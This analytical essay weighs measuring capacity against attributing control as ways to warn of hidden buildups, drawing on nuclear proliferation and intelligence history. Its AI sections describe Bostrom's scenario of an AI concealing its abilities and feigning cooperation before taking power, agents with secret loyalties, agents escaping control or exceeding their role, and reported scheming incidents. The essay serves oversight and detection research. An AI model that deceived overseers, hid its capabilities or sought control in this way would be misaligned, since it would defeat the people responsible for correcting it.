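When the analysts learned about the purchases, they overcorrected. In 2001 they judged that Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, though two years earlier their estimate had been 2015. Inspections later showed that 2007 was unrealistic. The commission's *Case Study* attributes the error to the habit of treating the purchase of parts as proof that a country can make them work. The analysts discovered the programme by learning who was buying, but they needed a better measure of Libya's skills and industry to estimate when it could have a weapon.

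Counting machines would have been more useful in Iraq's case, because one company supplied the country with a large number of them. But the declared uses were civilian, and many of the factories really were civilian, so someone still had to find out which machines were making rockets.

### Controls since 2003

Malaysian law did not cover the parts SCOPE made. The country's police chief said in 2004 that Tahir had committed no crime there, as Fox News' *Confessed nuclear black marketeer freed* reports, although Malaysia later detained him as a danger to the country. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt export controls and to outlaw the spread of nuclear weapons to non-state groups. The following month the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export rules, agreed that every member should be able to block the export of an unlisted item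 if it might be meant for a weapon.

New rules help only if officials enforce them. South Africa and Turkey already belonged to the group while firms there were supplying Khan, and membership made it easier for those firms to import what they needed. Governments also set up the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments. It had made 11 interceptions by mid-2005, according to RUSI's *The nuclear black market*.

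Officials who analyse purchase patterns look for orders that make more sense together than separately. They might notice that a trading company with no factory was buying aluminium tubes, vacuum pumps and motors, or that a buyer refused in one country had tried another. In 2005 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told one another about refusals but not approvals, so they could have spotted the second pattern more easily than the first. Neither method would have caught SCOPE's aluminium, which needed no licence.

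The analysis also depends on knowing which orders belong together. Khan's network placed its orders through different firms in different countries, and the Malaysian experts said they could not identify the parts without seeing much more of the assembly. Governments publish too little about the hidden buyers they have found this way for outsiders to judge how well the method works. RUSI has seen no network like Khan's in the two decades since, but Iran and North Korea have continued to buy for themselves using similar methods.

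Iran's drone engines show how a buyer can obtain technology through front companies and later through a friendly owner of the manufacturer. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *The Cat's Out of the Bag* (2025) traces the engine of the Shahed-136 attack drone to Limbach, a small German manufacturer. Iran probably obtained up to 34 engines in 2005–06 through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and an Iranian firm was advertising copies by 2011. A Chinese company later bought Limbach and then helped Russia mass-produce its own version of the drone. The report therefore recommends that governments screen foreign investment in makers of common dual-use goods, even small ones.

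Front companies remain common. Austria's government says a Vienna firm hid shipments for Russian missiles behind shell companies in eight countries and territories, from Turkey to South Korea (The Jerusalem Post's *Vienna firm supplied equipment for Russian missiles, Austria says*). In September 2026 the United States sanctioned 13 companies and people it accuses of buying arms for Iran (The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. sanctions 13 entities and targets Russian firms over Iranian weapons trade*, 2026).

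Leaked documents have exposed several recent cases. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) relays a *Die Zeit* investigation based on the toolmaker's internal documents. Yurchenko's *Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (2026) uses leaked documents to identify over 50 Russian defence companies with German, Swiss or Swedish machinery. A Swiss-linked firm in Russia had kept the machinery running with spare parts.

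In other cases the owners are not hidden. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) reports that 27 European companies have subsidiaries that still supply Russia's arms industry with goods such as lubricants and machine tools, and attributes this to vaguely worded sanctions and weak oversight.

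## Whether warning depends more on attributing control or on measuring capacity

Military analysts have long debated a similar choice, between estimating what an enemy can do and what it plans to do. Measuring productive capacity is the first kind of work. Attributing control is closer to the second, because a government can't assess a controller's plans without knowing who the controller is. But it may know who directs sixty factories and still misjudge that person's plans.

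### Capabilities and intentions

According to an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate an enemy's capabilities, not its intentions. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook first written for American intelligence analysts in the early 1970s, traces the rule to field commanders, who have to prepare for anything the enemy could do. In autumn 1950, American and allied forces in Korea advanced towards the Chinese border, assuming that China did not intend to intervene. They had prepared no defence when a large Chinese force attacked on 26 November.

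Grabo doesn't think governments can assess only capabilities, because they also need to know what is likely to happen. She adds that capabilities are hard to measure too. Analysts usually underestimate a buildup, and the Chinese deployment to Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least twice as large as most estimates. But American analysts overestimated Soviet missile strength in the 1950s. Intentions are sometimes easier to judge. It was clear for years that North Vietnam meant to supply its troops through Laos, but analysts struggled to estimate how much got through.

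Grabo's main point is that capabilities are often the best evidence of intentions. An extraordinary buildup "is often the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states rarely pay for a large force that they don't expect to use. In spring 1944, German commanders could tell from the forces gathering in Britain that an invasion was coming. Political signs are usually weaker evidence because, as Grabo explains in *Warning Intelligence* (1987), nobody can count them like tanks, and they are easier to fake.

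This is a good reason to invest in measurement, but it applies less well to civilian industry. An army on a border is expensive, has few other uses and clearly belongs to someone. Motor workshops that double their output may cover the expense through sales, and a boom in crop-spraying would produce the same output figures.

*Notes in National Intelligence* quotes an official American definition of an enemy's military capabilities as the courses of action "of which the enemy is physically capable". A course of action needs someone who can take it, so capability in this sense depends on control as well as capacity. Sixty workshops with sixty independent owners have a large combined capacity, but no single person can decide to divert all their motors. Military analysts can usually ignore the distinction between capacity and control because an army has commanders who direct its forces.

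### When possession is itself the warning

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a 1946 American plan for the international control of atomic energy, tried to avoid having to judge intentions. It first considered whether inspections could let countries run their own reactors safely. It concluded that no inspection system could work, because the same reactor produces heat for power stations and plutonium for bombs. It called for danger signals that were unambiguous and came early enough for other countries to act.

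*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It reasoned that if anyone else opened a uranium mine, that would be a "red light" whatever they planned to do with the ore. Seizing one of the agency's plants would be an equally clear signal. Inspectors would only have to establish who was operating a mine or reactor, which is much easier than establishing their purpose.

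The Soviet Union vetoed a version of the plan. The plan also relied on uranium being found in relatively few places, whereas no agency could own every workshop that winds motors. But a weaker rule might achieve something similar. If the law required anyone who directs many plants to declare it, undeclared common direction would itself be a warning, and investigators would not have to prove what the motors were for. Most honest groups would presumably declare, so the undeclared ones would be fewer and more suspicious.

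Later arms control agreements mostly left dual-use technology under national control. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 military technologies to find out why states could agree to limit some and not others. They focus on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends partly on how quickly someone can convert the technology from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Allowing inspections of a widely used technology is risky for a country because inspectors may learn about much else.

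Warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit them without inspectors. Civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell from military ones, but they have few uses, and states accepted inspections because the inspections revealed little about their other forces. In 1967 an American official observed that governments could often locate nuclear plants from outside but usually could not tell what went on inside.

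Agreement is least likely for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons and space systems, and they expect AI to belong there too. Motor workshops probably belong there as well. They suggest that states could regulate behaviour instead of limiting such capabilities, but acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

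Attributing control might give an earlier warning than watching behaviour, since someone can take control of a workshop long before misusing it. It might also expose fewer industrial secrets. An inspector who asks who can change the production schedule doesn't need to see how the winding machine works, though the contracts and payment records would still be sensitive. Vaynman and Volpe do not test this idea, because the agreements they study are between governments, whose identities are known.

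### Preparing in secret

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the risks of very capable AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a scenario in which an AI system goes through a covert preparation phase before trying to take power. It conceals its abilities and pretends to be cooperative while it gains whatever it needs, and it acts openly only when it is strong enough that secrecy no longer matters.

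A human group could do the same, and Germany's armed forces did something similar in the 1920s. With AI-run firms, preparing might mean gaining authority over many factories and letting them keep making ordinary goods, so production figures would hardly change until the end.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that companies may use their most advanced AI systems only internally, which could let them accumulate economic power undetected. Outsiders would know who controlled such a company but not what its systems could do. For this danger, measuring capability seems more useful than tracing ownership.

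### The case for attribution in four premises

The argument for putting extra effort into attributing control can be set out as follows:

1. General-purpose capacity reveals little about what it is for.
2. The danger depends on who can direct the capacity as a whole.
3. Common direction exists before anyone converts the capacity to a harmful use.
4. Analysts can find common direction with a tolerable rate of error.

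If all four are true, attribution should reveal a buildup earlier than counting does. The first three explain why finding common direction would be useful, and the fourth is about whether anyone can find it.

The purpose of some productive capacity is clear from the equipment itself. A hall full of uranium centrifuges has very few innocent uses, and a shipyard that installs heavy guns is building warships. Even ordinary goods can be suspicious in large enough amounts, which is Grabo's point about buildups.

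But the premise concerns only general-purpose capacity, and a careful controller would leave the specialised steps until last. How much warning those steps give depends on how long they take. If a factory needs two years of visible rebuilding before it can make weapons, inspectors have two years to notice. If it needs only a new customer and a week of retooling, they have almost no time. The premise is therefore strong for motors, lorries and computer chips, but weak for reactors and warships.

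Firms might also do great damage without anyone directing them as a group. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines through a series of sensible decisions. An automated fund then buys the company, and its batteries go into lorries that serve other automated companies. Eventually, banks, mines and factories run by algorithms trade with one another, and the economy grows quickly but serves hardly any human purpose.

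The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls a similar scenario the "production web". Kulveit and colleagues made the related argument in 2025 that even gradual improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity by eroding people's influence over the systems that govern their lives, without AI systems coordinating to seek power (summarised in Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026, *Signals in the Noise*).

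The essay raises doubts about its own scenario. Companies exist because somebody wants what they sell, and every chain of shareholders should end with human investors. Two firms might form a closed loop, with one making steel for mining robots and the other making robots to mine the iron ore for that steel, but nobody would have a reason to set this up on purpose.

Still, the objection succeeds against the premise as stated. An analyst who searched such an economy for a hidden controller would correctly find none and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. Better warning signs would be the share of output that people consume and the share of important decisions that they still make, both of which call for measurement. The second premise therefore holds only for a deliberate buildup.

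Sixty independent workshops could come under common direction overnight if a vendor sent all their AI agents an update, or if an intruder stole the password that lets the vendor do so. A thorough survey of ownership and contracts the day before would have found no controller.

It could, however, have found the means of control, such as a single login that could rewrite the instructions of sixty agents across the workshops, before anyone misused it. A map of such logins would show where a takeover could happen and which logins need protection. But it would also include many vendors that serve thousands of harmless factories, and it would not identify a future thief.

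Measurement is more useful after a sudden takeover. The new controller still has to collect the motors, store them and fit them to something, and observers may notice lorries going to an unfamiliar warehouse. The third premise is therefore more convincing when the controller prepares patiently than when it seizes control at the last moment.

A capable adversary is likely to hide control first, because it knows that analysts look for controllers and because a shell company costs far less than a false factory wall. Grabo similarly observes that political deception is easier than military deception. If control is the easiest thing to hide, analysts who concentrate on it may catch only careless people.

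But to use control, someone has to send instructions, pay directors or collect the goods, and each additional workshop creates another chance of a mistake that could reveal the controller. Loan records helped researchers connect 56 supertankers to one network, though only about six years after the network bought its first ships.

A model with a secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because it needs no messages. The fourth premise is the weakest. It is plausible for human controllers when investigators have legal powers and time, but nobody has shown that it holds for AI systems.

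### An example with numbers

Suppose an analyst watching an industry of sixty plants thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it conceals a dangerous buildup. The analyst could learn that output is well above the forecast, or that all sixty plants have the same undisclosed controller. The figures below are invented.

| Finding | Chance of the finding if there is a buildup | Chance if there is not | Probability of a buildup after the finding |
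|---|---|---|---|
| Output above forecast | 80% | 25% | 3.1% |
| One undisclosed controller | 70% | 2% | 26% |
| Both, if independent | 56% | 0.5% | 53% |
| One apparent controller, when the plants share an AI model | 70% | 20% | 3.4% |

The calculation starts from odds of 1 to 99 and uses the same odds formula as the twenty-workshop example. The output finding is 80/25 = 3.2 times as likely with a buildup as without one, so it raises the odds to 0.0323, a probability of 3.1 per cent. The controller finding is 70/2 = 35 times as likely, so it raises the odds to 0.354, a probability of 26 per cent.

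The findings differ so much because measuring output raises far more false alarms than tracing control. If ten of a thousand such industries concealed a buildup, measuring output would flag eight of the ten, along with about 248 harmless industries that are simply doing well. Tracing control would flag seven of the ten and about 20 harmless ones, such as a family business that is hiding its wealth from the tax authorities. An agency could investigate 27 cases properly, but probably not 256.

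This advantage can disappear if the analyst infers common control from behaviour and the plants all run the same AI model, as in the last row. With a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, tracing control would flag about 198 harmless industries and be hardly better than measuring output, and at about 22 per cent it would be no better.

A duty to declare common control would have the opposite effect. If it reduced harmless cases of hidden control from 2 to 0.5 per cent, the same finding would raise the probability of a buildup to 59 per cent. The law can therefore make attribution more informative even if investigators' methods do not improve.

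The 53 per cent figure is correct only if the two findings are independent, and they may not be. An investor who expects a boom might quietly buy plants and expand them, with no harmful purpose. If half of the harmless industries with a hidden controller also produce more than the forecast, the two findings together give a probability of only 36 per cent. Grabo warns of a related mistake, in which several reports seem to confirm one another but all come from the same original source.

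Measuring capacity gives slightly more reassurance than attributing control. The probability of a buildup falls from 1 per cent to 0.27 per cent if output is no higher than forecast, and to 0.31 per cent if a search finds no common controller. Neither result proves much about an adversary who is still preparing. Grabo notes that even a major mobilisation involves only a fraction of the steps on analysts' lists of warning signs, and that intelligence services detect fewer still.

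An agency could also combine the methods by measuring output everywhere and tracing control only where output is high. In the example, this would require about a quarter as much tracing and produce only about five false alarms. But it would find fewer than six of the ten buildups and miss any controller who kept output normal until the last moment.

### What open sources can reveal

The example assumes somebody can trace control, but much of the evidence for doing so is private. Bollinger and colleagues studied how much outsiders could learn from public and partly public information about AI systems that have escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and digital investigation, and identified 12 kinds of trace. The table gives their ratings for six and applies each to the motor workshops.

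| Trace | Feasibility | Value | What it might reveal about the workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' published conversations with misbehaving AI | High | High | Little, if the agents mostly deal with other software |
| Network traffic to companies that host AI models | Medium | High | That the workshops use the same host |
| Unexpected connections, or copies of an agent | Low; high with a regulator's access | High | That one agent is active in several workshops |
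| Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium | Shared suppliers or customers |
| Statistical fingerprints of an agent's set-up | Medium | Medium | That the same party may have set up the agents |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low | Nothing, because any AI-run firm may work like this |

Transcripts that users share online have produced the most evidence so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 of them. It found 698 credible incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that were related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its users do not want. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, though some of the rise may reflect more people using AI agents and posting about them. The method also depends on a user noticing something odd, and an AI-run workshop may have no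 such user.

Bollinger and colleagues regard traffic to the companies that host AI models as the most reliable structural sign, because a small number of cloud providers handle most advanced AI reasoning. They suggest outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access. This seems too optimistic, since they also say that cloud providers and model vendors have the best view of it. An agent that runs entirely on a workshop's own computers would also produce far less outside traffic.

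The paper is more cautious about open sources in general. It concludes that they cannot be used to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that many of the most revealing records, such as internal logs, are not public. The intruder at Hugging Face appeared a month after the paper came out and was eventually identified from the two companies' private records.

The difficulty of attribution depends on how control was lost. In one case the paper considers, an agent escapes and gathers its own resources. Investigators could probably trace it to its developer at first, but this would get harder as it acquired computers and money elsewhere. In another case, an institution deliberately gives an agent wide access, for example to manage military supplies, and the agent gradually exceeds its role. Everyone then knows which system is responsible, but it is hard to recognise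 that the system is no longer doing what its operators want.

Sixty AI-run workshops could combine both problems. Each owner would know which agent ran the workshop and might be satisfied with it, but nobody would be able to see that all sixty agents favoured the same buyer. Public purchasing records might reveal this if the buyer were a government supplier. For private sales, an analyst would need customs data or the workshops' own accounts.

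### Cost, delay, privacy and deception

| | Measuring capacity | Attributing control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per site for large plants, high for small workshops | Low for honest firms, very high for a determined hider |
| Delay | Often quick, but the sign may appear late | Often slow, but the sign may exist early |
| Privacy | Little intrusion from outside; inspections may expose trade secrets | Requires names, payments, contracts or agents' logs |
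| Deception | Hard to hide a large plant, easy to disguise its purpose | Cheap to hide an owner, harder to hide every order and payment |

The effort needed to attribute control varies widely. A search of a good company register can clear thousands of honest firms in an afternoon, but identifying one controller with careful nominees may take a team years. The effort needed to measure capacity also varies, depending on the size of the sites. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but a survey of small workshops would need inspectors in each one.

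Warning time depends mostly on delay, which is easy to misjudge for both methods. A satellite may photograph a new factory within days, but a controller that already has enough factories won't build any new ones to photograph. The time between visible preparation and action also varies greatly. Grabo reports that some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May. In Hungary in 1956, the preparations took only a few days. Tracing control takes longer than measuring capacity, and it is useful for warning only if investigators begin while the controller is still preparing.

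Attributing control intrudes more on privacy than measuring capacity does. Counting roofs and megawatts reveals little about any individual, but searching for hidden controllers can mean reading the bank records and contracts of many innocent owners. The 20 harmless industries in the example would contain 1,200 plants. An agency could limit the intrusion by starting with narrow questions, such as whether any outside party can change the instructions of several firms' agents, and requesting payment records only if the answer is yes.

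If defenders both trace control and measure capacity, an adversary has to hide both, and the best ways of hiding them conflict. Spreading production over many small workshops makes it harder to measure but creates more directors, contracts and payments for investigators to find. A single large plant under one trusted manager leaves fewer traces of control but is much easier to see from above.

### When each should lead

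Warning should rely more on measuring capacity than on attributing control when the equipment is specialised, when conversion is slow, or when a few suppliers make something that everyone needs. AI chips are an example of the last case, and most already have a known corporate owner. Measurement should also take priority when the controller is known but their strength is uncertain, as with a foreign army or a large AI company that keeps its best systems to itself. The same applies in a crisis, when military readiness usually becomes a better guide to intentions than politics, according to Grabo. By then there is also little time to trace ownership through a chain of shell companies.

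Attributing control should take priority over measuring capacity when the capacity is general-purpose, spread over many small firms and quick to convert, provided that investigators can obtain better evidence of common control than similar behaviour. A complete list of the sixty workshops' winding machines would be no more informative than a list of the machines at the Malaysian factory that supplied Libya. An extra analyst looking for shared payments, credentials and instructions would probably add the most warning time in these industries.

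The best use of extra effort also depends on what defenders already know. A government that has good production statistics but no idea who directs its small manufacturers will learn more from a first serious investigation of who controls them than from refining the statistics. But a government that has identified a controller and has no estimate of what the plants can make won't know whether it has weeks or years to respond, a difficulty American analysts had with Libya.
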